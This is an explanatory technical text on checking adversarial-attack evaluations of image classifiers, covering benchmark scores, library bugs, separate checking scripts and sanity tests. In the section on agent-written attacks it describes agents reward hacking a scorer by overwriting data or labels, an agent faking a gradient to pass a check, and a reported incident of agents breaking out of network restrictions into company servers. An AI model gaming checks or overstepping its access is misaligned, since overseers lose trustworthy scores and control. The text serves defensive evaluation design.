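The benchmark also constructs an ideal attack, written $*$, by taking the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. The upper limit $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest bound at which this ideal attack fools the model on every image. In the form that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give it, the optimality score is

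$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy on unaltered images. The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area for an attack that finds nothing, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the ideal one on every image scores 1, or 100%.

Take four images that the model classifies correctly, with perturbations in brightness levels (the numbers are invented):

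| Image | Smallest found by any attack | Found by attack A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | none |

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is 8. The area under each curve equals the average perturbation, with a failure counting as 8. That gives 5 for the ideal attack and (2 + 5 + 8 + 8)/4 = 5.75 for attack A, so

$$\xi_A = \frac{8 - 5.75}{8 - 5} = 0.75$$

At a bound of exactly 5 levels, attack A and the ideal attack both fool the model on two of the four images, so they would appear equal if compared only at that bound. The score, however, covers the whole curve.

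The score depends on which attacks are in the pool. If a new attack finds perturbations of 1, 3, 5 and 7, $\varepsilon_0$ drops to 7, the ideal area to 4 and attack A's score to 58%, although attack A's own results haven't changed. A score near 100% therefore means that no other tested attack did much better. If every attack in the pool fails against a defence for the same reason, that failure can't be detected from the score.

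### Bugs and different defaults

Different implementations of the same attack can score very differently. One example is APGD, the form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations measured by the ℓ1 norm, the original code scored an average of 90.9% over the five models, while ART's version averaged about 26%. With no limit on the perturbation, the original succeeded on every image and ART's version on 98.8%, so the two differed mainly in how large a perturbation they needed. The gap was smaller for the ℓ∞ norm, where the original scored 97.5% and ART's version 77.5%.

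*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà and colleagues, attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib without mentioning that it applies to the ℓ1 norm. In the longer version of *AttackBench* by Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), AdvLib's scores on the five models average only about 81%.

Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART starts APGD from five random points by default, while the original implementation and AdvLib start from one. Five starts use up the passes the benchmark allows before the search can reach smaller bounds. This isn't a bug, and a user can change it with one setting. The extra starts hurt ART's score in the benchmark, but they should make an attack stronger in an ordinary evaluation with a fixed bound, such as 8/255, and no limit on passes.

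The number of starts may not explain the whole gap. ART's version averaged 822 forward and 354 backward passes per image, well under the total of 2,000, while the original used nearly equal numbers of each. Adding starts would not by itself produce over twice as many forward passes as backward ones, so the programs probably differ in some other way too. Rerunning ART's version with a single start would show how much the number of starts matters.

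A different default loss may explain the results on ImageNet, where AdvLib's APGD scored 97% for the ℓ∞ norm and the original only 39.1%. The original used cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero. AdvLib defaults to the DLR loss, which Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem by staying the same when all the class scores are multiplied by a constant. But the original scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, so the choice of loss matters far more for some models than for others.

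Code can also be correct but wasteful. For two attacks, FAB and Carlini–Wagner, some versions compute the gradients of two class scores separately and then subtract them. Computing the gradient of the difference gives the same answer:

$$\nabla (z_i - z_j) = \nabla z_i - \nabla z_j$$

Computing the gradients separately takes two backward passes per step instead of one. Each step is just as good, but the attack can take fewer steps within the budget.

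The actual bugs that Cinà and colleagues describe are crashes. They count five programming errors but give details of only three, along with a feature that most libraries lack:

- The original code for BB, an attack that starts from an already misclassified image, crashes if it can't find such a starting point for every image in the batch.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes during batch processing if an image's label equals the number of classes.
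- The ℓ0 version of an attack called FMN crashes in Foolbox during the projection step. (The ℓ0 norm counts how many values have changed.)
- Only AdvLib lets users set a separate bound for each image in a fixed-bound attack.

A crash is easier to notice than a wrong result, but it can still bias an evaluation. If a researcher drops the images for which BB finds no starting point, the remaining images may be easier to attack, which would make the success rate too high.

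The benchmark shows that some widely available code searches much less efficiently than other code for the same attack, so a paper that used only a weak version may have overestimated a defence. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor go further, suggesting that faulty evaluations may have inflated published results and that their findings could lead to a complete re-evaluation of the field. To find out which papers overestimated a defence, someone would have to rerun their evaluations, which is much easier when a paper names the library's version and lists all its settings. The benchmark's scores also apply to the code as Cinà and colleagues ran it, and maintainers may have changed it since.

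### An attack that never searched

According to the detailed tables in the longer version of *AttackBench*, APGD from Torchattacks made one forward pass per image and no backward passes when Cinà and colleagues ran it on batches of CIFAR-10 images, so it never searched for adversarial examples. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, which is the share of unaltered images that this model gets wrong.

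Given one image at a time, the same attack made about 800 passes of each kind, succeeded on every image and scored 98.5%. The fault therefore involves batches. It could be in Torchattacks, in the wrapper that counts the passes or in how the two interact, and the published results don't show which.

The idle runs also reveal a problem with the benchmark. By the formula, an attack that finds nothing should score 0, but these runs score between 56% and 71% in the tables. For the ℓ∞ norm on the undefended model, the idle attack scored 66%, ahead of FGSM at 56.2%, although FGSM had fooled the model on 99.8% of the images. The benchmark's software apparently treats failures differently from the published formula. This makes the scores of attacks that often fail doubtful, but it should hardly affect the scores of attacks that succeed on nearly every image, including both versions of APGD compared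 above.

Counting passes would have exposed the idle attack immediately. A 100-step PGD run should make about 100 backward passes per image, and a count of zero means the program never used a gradient.

### Combining several implementations

None of the attacks in *AttackBench* reached an average score of 100%, so even the best missed smaller perturbations that others found. Scionis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *AttackBench*, therefore chose combinations of attacks that make up for each other's failures. They split a total budget unevenly, giving some attacks 100 or 200 passes and others as many as 1,000.

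They tested the combinations on 13 models that they had not used to choose them. Under the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, a combination with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under the ℓ1 norm, a combination with 4,000 passes did so on 8 models, and one with 12,000 did so on all 13. The comparison somewhat favours the new combinations, because Scionis and colleagues judged both methods by the optimality score, which rewards finding the smallest perturbation, whereas AutoAttack's designers built it to find errors within one fixed bound.

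Using attack code from several sources also makes an evaluation less vulnerable to a bug that weakens one attack, but not to a bug that lets an attack exceed the perturbation bound.

### Testing an attack with a bound of zero

Users discover some faults when a library gives an odd result. An undated list of user reports about Torchattacks, Ecosyste.ms' *Harry24k/adversarial-attacks-pytorch issues and pull requests*, includes an open report that FGSM changes the image even when $\varepsilon$ is 0, and a closed one that accuracy under PGD with a bound of zero differed from accuracy on unaltered images. These are users' claims, and the cause may lie in their own code, but they suggest a useful unit test (a short automatic test of one part of a program).

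With $\varepsilon = 0$, the FGSM formula returns the original image, and PGD can't move because its permitted region contains only one point. The test takes three lines (again a sketch with invented names, for images on the 0-to-1 scale and a model without random components):

```
out = attack(model, images, labels, epsilon=0)
assert abs(out - images).max() <= 0.000001
assert accuracy(model, out) == accuracy(model, images)
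```

If the images differ, the size of the largest change suggests where to look:

| Largest change | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| About 0.0000001 | Harmless rounding when the code normalises the image and reverses it |
| Up to 0.002 | Rounding fractional pixel values to whole brightness levels |
| 0.031 | The code replaced the zero with a default bound of 8/255 |
| Up to about 2 | The code clipped normalised inputs to the range from 0 to 1 |

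Python code can easily replace an epsilon of 0 with the default by mistake. The expression `epsilon or 8/255` gives 8/255 when `epsilon` is 0, because Python treats zero as false. If the attacked images are identical to the originals but the model's accuracy differs, the attack may have left the model in training mode, in which some layers behave differently.

Testing an attack with a bound of zero can't reveal an error that multiplies the bound, because any multiple of zero is zero. The staged attack from 2024 would have passed this test, since 20 stages of size zero add up to no change. An attack on normalised inputs with a wrongly scaled bound would also pass.

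Catching those errors requires a test with a positive bound and an answer the programmer can work out by hand. One such test uses an input with two values, both 0.5, and a loss of $2x_1 - x_2$. The loss rises with the first value and falls with the second, so with a bound of 0.1 the correct result is (0.6, 0.4). FGSM should return this result after one step, and PGD should reach it and stay there. The staged attack should also return it after any number of stages, provided each stage has enough steps to reach the bound. With the faulty loop, the staged attack would return (0.7, 0.3) after two stages and (1.0, 0.0) after five.

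## How can adversarial examples be checked separately from the attack?

Unit tests run an attack on small inputs with known answers, so they can miss a fault that appears only in the full evaluation, such as a loop that passes the wrong image to a correct function. An evaluator can catch these faults by checking the examples the attack produced.

After the bug in their staged attack, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) split their evaluation into two programs, which they describe in the February 2025 revision of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The attack script searches for adversarial examples and saves the final ones to disk. A standalone checking script loads that file and scores the examples against the original defence and the original data. Because the checking script contains no attack code, a mistake in the attack's bookkeeping can't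 carry over into the score.

### The two scripts

In outline, the attack script looks like this (both sketches use invented names and images on the 0-to-1 scale):

```
# attack.py
images, labels = load_test_images(indices)
examples = run_attack(working_model, images, labels, settings, seed)
save("examples.npy", examples)               # 32-bit numbers, unrounded
save("run.json", indices, settings, seed)
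```

The checking script repeats none of the search:

```
# check.py
EPSILON, TOLERANCE = 8/255, 0.000001
examples = load("examples.npy")
assert load("run.json").indices == PLANNED_INDICES
originals, labels = load_test_images(PLANNED_INDICES)
model = load_released_defence(mode="evaluation")

assert examples.shape == originals.shape
assert all_finite(examples)
assert examples.min() >= 0 and examples.max() <= 1
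assert abs(examples - originals).max() <= EPSILON + TOLERANCE
print(mean(model.predict(examples) == labels))
```

The attack script has a `working_model` because attackers often alter a defence to make adversarial examples easier to find. Zhang and colleagues replaced the defence's CrossMax vote with a plain average, searched for adversarial examples on the altered model and then tried them on the real one. This change alone lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6%. When one program holds both models, a programmer can easily score the altered one by mistake, so the checking script loads only the released defence.

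### What to save and what to load again

The attack script should save the adversarial examples as unrounded numbers, since an ordinary image file would round every value. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take about 12 megabytes in 32-bit format. If the threat model requires image files, the attack script should save those instead, and the checking script should read the files that the attacker would send.

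Each row in the file needs the dataset index of its original image. Many data loaders shuffle images, so without these indices the checking script might compare an adversarial example with the wrong original. Failed attempts must stay in the file too, with either the last candidate or the unaltered image in their row. Comparing the indices with a planned list catches missing images and easy images that appear several times.

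The settings, random seed and library versions let someone repeat the attack when a check fails, which is often the quickest way to find the cause. They are not used to calculate the score.

The checking script must load everything else from its source:

- It takes the original images from the dataset, because the attack may have overwritten its own copy. If the staged attack had saved its first stage's output as "the original", a later check against that file would have passed.
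- It takes the labels from the dataset as well. Attack code sometimes replaces them with the model's own predictions or with the classes it wants the model to choose.
- It loads the defence from the released code and weights and sets it to evaluation mode.
- The value of $\varepsilon$ comes from the defence's published claim. If the script read it from the attack's settings, a wrong bound there would approve itself.

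Scoring the unaltered images before the attacked ones helps catch setup errors. If the model's accuracy on the unaltered images differs from the published figure, the script has probably loaded the wrong weights or prepared the images incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original AutoAttack evaluation on their copy of the defence. The results agreed with the figures in the designers' code repository, so their stronger attack was at least tested on a faithful copy.

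### Why the order of the checks matters

The check starts with the array's shape because numerical software can subtract arrays of different shapes without raising an error. If the file contains one image instead of a thousand, the program may compare that image with every original.

A calculation such as zero divided by zero produces a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison of size with NaN is false. A program that rejects a file only *if the largest change exceeds the limit* will therefore accept a NaN. The sketch instead asserts that the largest change is *at most* the limit. NaN fails this assertion too, but a separate test for NaN gives a clearer error message. If an image containing NaN passed the check, the model's class scores would probably also be NaN. The program would then pick an arbitrary class and usually count the image as a successful attack.

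The range test comes next, followed by the norm test, with a small tolerance for floating-point rounding. If the images are stored as unsigned 8-bit integers, both arrays should be converted to a larger format that allows negative numbers before subtracting. Otherwise, negative differences wrap around. For example, 5 − 250 becomes 11, so a pixel that fell by 245 levels would appear to have changed by 11.

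The model runs only after all these tests have passed. Stopping at the first failure is the right choice during development, because an oversized perturbation usually means the code is wrong. For a final count, the script can instead replace each invalid example with its original image, which the rules always allow, and score the result. Robust accuracy then remains a true upper bound, provided the number of replacements appears next to it.

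### A two-stage attack under the check

Suppose the faulty loop of the staged attack runs for two stages on two tiny "images" with three values each. The table gives the values in brightness levels, with a bound of 8:

| | Image 0 | Image 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 50, 200 | 30, 120, 252 |
| After stage 1 | 108, 42, 208 | 38, 128, 255 |
| After stage 2 | 116, 34, 216 | 30, 120, 247 |
| Largest change from stage 1 | 8 | 8 |
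| Largest change from original | 16 | 5 |

The attack script saves the last outputs, divided by 255. A version of the checking script that prints each result would show this:

```
shape            (2, 3), expected (2, 3)       ok
missing values   0                             ok
pixel range      0.118 to 0.969                ok
largest change   0.0627, allowed 0.0314        FAILED at image 0
```

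The norm check fails because 16/255, about 0.0627, exceeds the limit of 8/255. Nothing else about the file looks wrong. If the changes had been measured from the output of stage 1, both images would have passed, each with a change of exactly 8/255.

Image 1 is within the limit even though the same faulty code produced it, because its values happened to move back towards the original. It may be a valid adversarial example. This is a good reason to store each image's norm as well as the maximum. If only a few images exceed the limit, the code may be mishandling a special case. A norm near 16 for most images suggests that the code applied the limit twice.

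### Defences that answer differently each time

A defence with random components can classify the same saved image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so the score from a single run depends partly on chance. Zhang and colleagues ran each test ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation. Under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy averaged 11.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

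Someone who reported only the best of the ten runs would get a lower number without improving the attack. If the results follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

$$11.3 - 1.54 \times 2.5 \approx 7.5$$

With a hundred runs, the expected minimum drops to about 5%. A defender who reported the highest run would raise the figure by just as much.

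The same selection can happen inside the attack, where it is harder to notice. Imagine a useless attack whose candidates fool the model only when the noise is unlucky, in 2% of runs. If the attack tries 500 candidates and stops at the first success, the chance that it reports one is

$$1 - 0.98^{500} > 0.999 .$$

The attack code would count nearly every image as a success, but only about 2% of the saved images fool the model when the checking script runs them with fresh noise. The checking script needs its own random seeds because, if it shares the attack's seed, it may repeat the same noise that let an image fool the model by chance.

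Combining attacks raises the same problem. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on a given image in 10% of runs. A program that runs both and keeps whichever succeeded will record a success 19% of the time, although neither saved image works in more than 10% of runs. To avoid this, the program can choose the stronger example with one set of noise draws and score it with another.

An evaluator may reasonably count an image as broken if the model misclassifies it in any of several runs, for instance because a real attacker could submit the image repeatedly. This rule also makes unaltered images fail more often. An unaltered image that the model gets wrong in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. The evaluator should score the unaltered images under the same rule so that readers can see how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the attack.

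Zhang and colleagues also attacked the images that the model had misclassified before any change. This would be pointless with a deterministic model, but a randomized model may classify the same image correctly the next time. If the program has saved that image unaltered, it then counts as a success for the defence even though it was never attacked.

Repeating the runs doesn't replace testing on more images. The standard deviation of 2.5 points describes how results vary from run to run, but doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 100 test images.

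### Challenges that scored submitted images

The practice of scoring adversarial examples separately from the attack predates the staged attack's bug. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to be robust and set up the *MNIST Challenge* (2017) to find out how far other researchers could lower its accuracy. Participants emailed a file with altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, one per row. Every pixel had to lie between 0 and 1 and within 0.3 of its original value. The organisers checked the file, ran their network on it and replied with the prediction for every image.

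They did this with a short script, *run_attack.py*. A public copy runs its checks in almost the same order as the sketch above: shape, pixel range together with missing values, distance from the originals, and prediction. The script loads the original test images itself. If any pixel has changed by more than 0.3 plus a tolerance of 0.0001, it prints the largest change and stops without computing an accuracy. The tolerance is a hundred times larger than 32-bit rounding requires, but is only a fortieth of a brightness level.

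The organisers initially kept the network's weights secret because they wanted black-box attacks, but they published a checksum of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When they released the weights in October 2017, participants could use the checksum to confirm that the organisers hadn't swapped the network. A leaderboard for white-box attacks followed and accepted entries until May 2022.

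The companion *CIFAR10 Challenge* used the same procedure with pixel values from 0 to 255. A participant who forgot to multiply by 255 would submit nearly black images with values between 0 and 1. These images would pass the range test, and only the norm test would detect the mistake.

### How a verification competition treats borderline cases

VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, needs stricter rules. Its entrants are programs that either prove a property of a network or find a counterexample, which is a permitted input that violates the property. If the property is that no input change up to $\varepsilon$ alters the network's answer, a counterexample is an adversarial example. A correct result of either kind earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150.

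When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that the organisers ignore the network outputs in the submitted file and recompute them from the submitted input. This protects the score from counterexamples that hold only on a program's inaccurate copy of the network.

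Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the limits, but a tolerance can force judges to accept contradictory answers. Suppose a network withstands every change of up to 8 levels but fails at 8.01. One program proves that the network is robust up to 8, and another returns an input with a change of 8.01 as a counterexample. If the tolerance covers the extra 0.01, the judges have to accept both answers.

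Since 2026 the organisers have therefore applied no tolerance to the input. They do allow a small tolerance on the output, because different computers can compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input. If the recomputed output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise a rival program that reports a proof.

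*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports two sets of results, one requiring an exact violation and the other allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. The organisers had found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. For 2026 they fixed the software versions and ran the check on a CPU. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline decisions repeatable but doesn't show which machine is right.

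If the limit must hold exactly, the attack can first compute each pixel's lowest and highest permitted values in the number format of the saved file, then clip its final result to them.

The 2026 competition also had a bug of a kind that only a check of the final file can find. Agate, a new program by David Shriver, came last of thirteen with a score of zero. Shriver attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the step that processed counterexamples after the search, which made them invalid. The organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate and confirmed none of its claimed violations. It is unclear how many of the 955 came from this bug, because the program had other limitations too. The search may well have found real counterexamples before that step, so a test of the search alone could have passed.

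### Errors that pass every check

A checking script can show that adversarial examples are valid, but not that the attack searched well. The *MNIST Challenge* leaderboard for white-box attacks lists results against a single network. A version of FGSM left the network's accuracy at 96.40%, a single PGD run with the usual loss left it at 92.52%, and the best entry, from August 2021, left it at 88.00%. Each figure is a true upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack, but anyone who used only FGSM would have overestimated that accuracy by at least eight points.

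The check also misses a mistake that both scripts contain. Suppose they share a function that loads and normalises the images, and it causes the attack to apply its bound on the wrong scale. The checking script then measures on the same wrong scale, so the file passes.

Checking the loaded data can often reveal such errors. CIFAR-10 stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so every original value on the 0-to-1 scale should be a multiple of 1/255, apart from rounding. Normalised or resized images fail this test. A checking script helps even more if a second person writes it from the description of the threat model, without copying code from the attack.

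If the description is wrong, both people will implement the same wrong rules. They may test a bound of 8/255 when the defence claims robustness only up to 4/255, or use a different norm. A saved image also doesn't show how the attacker found it. An attack limited to a thousand queries may have used a million, or read the weights. Keeping the weights secret, as Mądry and colleagues did at first, prevents the attack from reading them, and a program that counts queries, like the model wrapper in *AttackBench*, enforces the query limit.

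### Attack code written by AI agents

In recent work, the author of an attack is often an AI agent, meaning a language model that can run code, read the results and try again. People can then read only a small share of the attacks line by line, so the score has to come from a check that doesn't depend on trusting the author.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, over two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It scored 2,278.6 points against the winner's 2,344.0. Its absence from the list of programs with incorrect results is good evidence that its counterexamples are correct, because the organisers recomputed them. It is weaker evidence for its proofs, since the competition can expose a false proof only when another program finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal.

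In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can break published defences. They started from 612,495 papers, narrowed these to 211 suitable defences with public code, and managed to run the defences of 46 papers, in 51 implementations. They also added 24 defences from a self-study course, with code written to be easy to analyse.

For each defence, an agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the model, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images. The bound is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The agent must return 1,000 altered images but may use any method to make them, since the score depends only on the images. This is the two-script practice with an agent in place of the attack script. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the robust accuracy of every defence. For a single number, they suggest the average, or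 the number of defences whose accuracy falls below half its original value.

Their own agent worked in four steps. It had to run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM and extend that to an iterative attack. In the table, a defence counts as broken if its accuracy was more than halved. The last two rows come from Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*:

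| Agent's language model | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is uncertain because the first version of the paper gives both 6 and 9 of 51 defences for the same model. The gap between the rates on course code and real code is far larger than that discrepancy. Old software was one obstacle. In the first version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early release of TensorFlow. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

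The natural maximum is not 100% either, because the collection includes adversarially trained models that are partly robust. If a model truly keeps more than half of its accuracy, no valid attack can break it under this rule. The average model in Bunzel's collection kept well over half of its accuracy under attack, so it would not count as broken.

Carlini and colleagues also looked at where the agents got stuck. Some had correctly rebuilt a randomised defence but didn't realise it, because the outputs didn't exactly match the original's. They should have compared averages over many runs. In another case, a component had no gradient, so an agent wrote a gradient function that returned the sum of the input pixels. This function would have passed a test for a nonzero gradient. If the code gives every pixel that same positive number, FGSM only brightens the whole image. The description doesn't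 make clear whether the agent misunderstood the task or was only trying to get past an intermediate check. Either way, testing the altered images on the model would show that the attack failed, since they don't fool it. Readers can look for further cases in the logs of the agents' runs, on the web page *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*.

### Keeping the scorer out of the author's reach

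An agent working towards a score may raise it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the agent can write to the checking script's files, it can overwrite the original images with its own, so that every perturbation measures zero. It can also raise $\varepsilon$, change the labels or damage the defence's weights until the model gets everything wrong. A person can make the same changes by accident when the attack and checking scripts share a folder.

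File permissions on a shared computer may not be enough to protect the scorer. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) recounts a security evaluation in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards went looking for solutions to the benchmark. They used previously unknown software flaws to get around network restrictions and broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The incident is a reason to treat the scorer as something an agent might attack, although these agents were not attacking image classifiers.

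It is safer to run the checking script on a separate machine with its own copies of the data and the defence. The agent keeps a working copy of everything it needs and hands over only an array of numbers. The script should accept only plain numerical arrays, because some Python file formats can execute code when a program opens them.

Randomised defences also need a limit on repeated scoring. An agent with unlimited submissions can resubmit the same images until the noise happens to produce a favourable score. To prevent this, the script can give approximate scores during development and compute the final score only once, with newly drawn noise.

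*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write attack algorithms, which search for text that forces a language model to produce a chosen output. During development, the agents see their average loss on training targets. The final ranking uses targets they can't access, and all methods get the same amount of computation. People can also step in if an agent starts reward hacking.

The hidden targets matter even when nobody cheats, because the attack with the best training score can be weaker on new requests. In one test, the researchers tuned each attack on a single request and then tried it on 40 others. On the training request, an existing method called I-GCG reached a loss of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the agents' best method (a lower loss means a stronger attack). On the new requests, I-GCG had a loss of 0.91 and succeeded 48% of the time, while the agents' method had a loss of 0.23 and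 succeeded 80% of the time.

Image attacks are less exposed to this problem, because each altered image shows by itself whether the attack worked and doesn't have to work on others. But even with a well-protected scorer, an agent's failure isn't evidence that a defence is robust. *AutoAdvExBench* includes *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the defence that the staged attack targeted. In the first version's results, no agent broke it, and the best attempt lowered its accuracy only from about 85% to 84%, although Zhang and colleagues' corrected attack had removed most of the accuracy of their own copy of the defence.

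## How can one test whether an attack is strong enough?

A checking script can verify every adversarial example in a file, but it can't show how many the attack missed. To measure an attack's strength, an evaluator has to run it on a problem whose answer they partly know. Sometimes they can deduce the answer, as when a large enough perturbation bound lets an attacker turn every image grey. Otherwise, they can build a model with a known weakness or work out the answer by another method.

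### Checks based on an attack's results

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluations of defences. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations they knew to be wrong. Five of the checks need only the attack's results:

| What the results should show | Basis |
|---|---|
| The success rate never falls as ε grows | Logic |
| Accuracy is no better than chance once ε reaches half the brightness range | Logic |
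| With no limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeds on every image | Logic |
| Many small steps beat a single step | Strong expectation |
| Attacks that use gradients beat attacks that don't | Strong expectation |

The first three rows describe properties that the model must have as a matter of logic. A real attack's results can still fall short of them, in which case the attack has certainly missed adversarial examples.

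An attack's success rate should not fall as the perturbation bound grows, because every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images at 4/255 but only 55 at 8/255, it missed at least five vulnerable images at the larger bound. An evaluator can also count the successes from 4/255 at the larger bound, which gives a better estimate of how many images are vulnerable. But the success rate can then never fall, which hides the problem, so it helps to compare the separate runs first.

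Sabre's designers exceeded the limit for grey images. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for Euclidean distance on MNIST, where the median distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is below 9. A defence can't credibly claim a larger median distance than that.

With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should reduce accuracy to 0%, because it can replace the image with one that the model classifies differently, unless the model always gives the same answer. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting, ran this check with a bound of 255/255. On one network, an iterative attack called MIM left accuracy at 16%. On another, the single-step attack FGSM reached 0% while the iterative attacks did not, even though iterative attacks are expected to be at least as strong. The study attributes these failures to gradient masking under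 the usual loss.

An unlimited attack can also fail because its steps are too small or too few. Forty steps of 2/255, for example, move a pixel value by at most 80 levels, however large the bound is. The evaluator therefore has to increase the step size or the number of steps along with the bound.

An attack's success with unlimited perturbations is weak evidence that it searches well close to the original image. Starting from a blank image, an unlimited attack on the *Ensemble everything everywhere* defense could produce a picture with cat-like features. Zhang and colleagues note that this suggested the gradients were usable, yet they found severe gradient masking when perturbations were limited to 8/255.

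### Why the other two checks are only expectations

PGD with small steps follows a different path from FGSM, so FGSM can succeed on an occasional image where PGD fails. Over hundreds of images, though, PGD should do much better. If it doesn't, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step. The attack should make progress at most steps. If it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

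An attacker with full access to a model can run any black-box attack too, so the best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box one. A particular gradient attack can still do worse than a gradient-free one, but when that happens, masked gradients are the likely cause.

The comparison works best image by image. Suppose a gradient attack fools a model on 50 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack fools it on 40. The averages look normal. But if the gradient attack failed on 15 of those 40, robust accuracy is at most 35%, and those 15 images are where to look for the fault. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework that screens evaluations automatically, sets a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. A screen like this would miss the 15 images if it compared only averages.

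Gradient-free attacks can fail as well, and comparing attacks does not expose the failure when every kind fails together. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers that mask gradients although all their components are differentiable. Two gradient-free methods partly overcame the masking: Square Attack, which searches by random changes, and a version of PGD that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Randomised ensembles of these classifiers defeated both methods and came close to the best known AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

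For defences with random components, the checklist recommends fixing the randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the cause, and the attack code probably has a fault. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

### When to stop adding steps

Another item on the checklist is to double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had not converged. Carlini and colleagues write that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, though in some cases a million were necessary. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

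More steps helped when attacking the *Ensemble everything everywhere* defence. A plain PGD attack with 500 steps reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54.0%, compared with 61.8% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that such a simple attack did better, and think the extra steps helped it cope with the defence's randomness.

An attack with a gradient of zero passes the doubling test, so a flat curve may mean either that the search found the best point or that it never moved.

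Some defence papers use these checks as positive evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) shows that accuracy under PGD falls as the bound and the number of steps grow, and presents this as further evidence that its defence doesn't obfuscate gradients. The evidence is weak because partly masked gradients can produce the same decline, but with higher accuracy throughout. Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some useless defences to satisfy every item.

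### Planting an adversarial example

In every check so far, the number of adversarial examples within the bound is unknown. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces the binarisation test, which alters the model so that each test image has at least one such example.

Most classifiers consist of a long series of layers that turns an image into a list of features, and a final linear layer that turns the features into class scores. The test keeps everything except the final layer, since whatever obstructs the attack is usually in the earlier layers. For each test image it works as follows:

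1. Draw 999 random images from inside the ε-ball around the original, and one from a corner of the ball, where every value has changed by exactly ε. A small gap separates the inner images from the edge.
2. Run the original and all the new images through the network and record their features.
3. Train a new final layer that puts the original and the inner images in class 0 and the corner image in class 1. If no linear layer separates them perfectly, skip this test image.
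4. Scale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old one's, because some attacks fail on very large or very small scores.
5. Run the attack from the original evaluation against the new model, starting from the original image. It succeeds if it finds any image within the ε-ball that the model puts in class 1.

The corner image is a valid adversarial example by construction, so if the attack finds nothing, the model's robustness cannot explain the failure. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of at least 95%.

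The test also has to be hard enough, or any attack would pass. Trying random images from the ball as well gives a measure of the difficulty. If they succeed almost as often as the attack, a good score is not evidence that the attack is strong. The test gets harder with more inner images or a dividing line closer to the corner image, and easier with more planted examples.

Some researchers recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random guessing. Easing the test gives the attack several chances to pass, so a reader needs the success rates of both the attack and random guessing to judge the result.

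### How published evaluations did

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the corresponding defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

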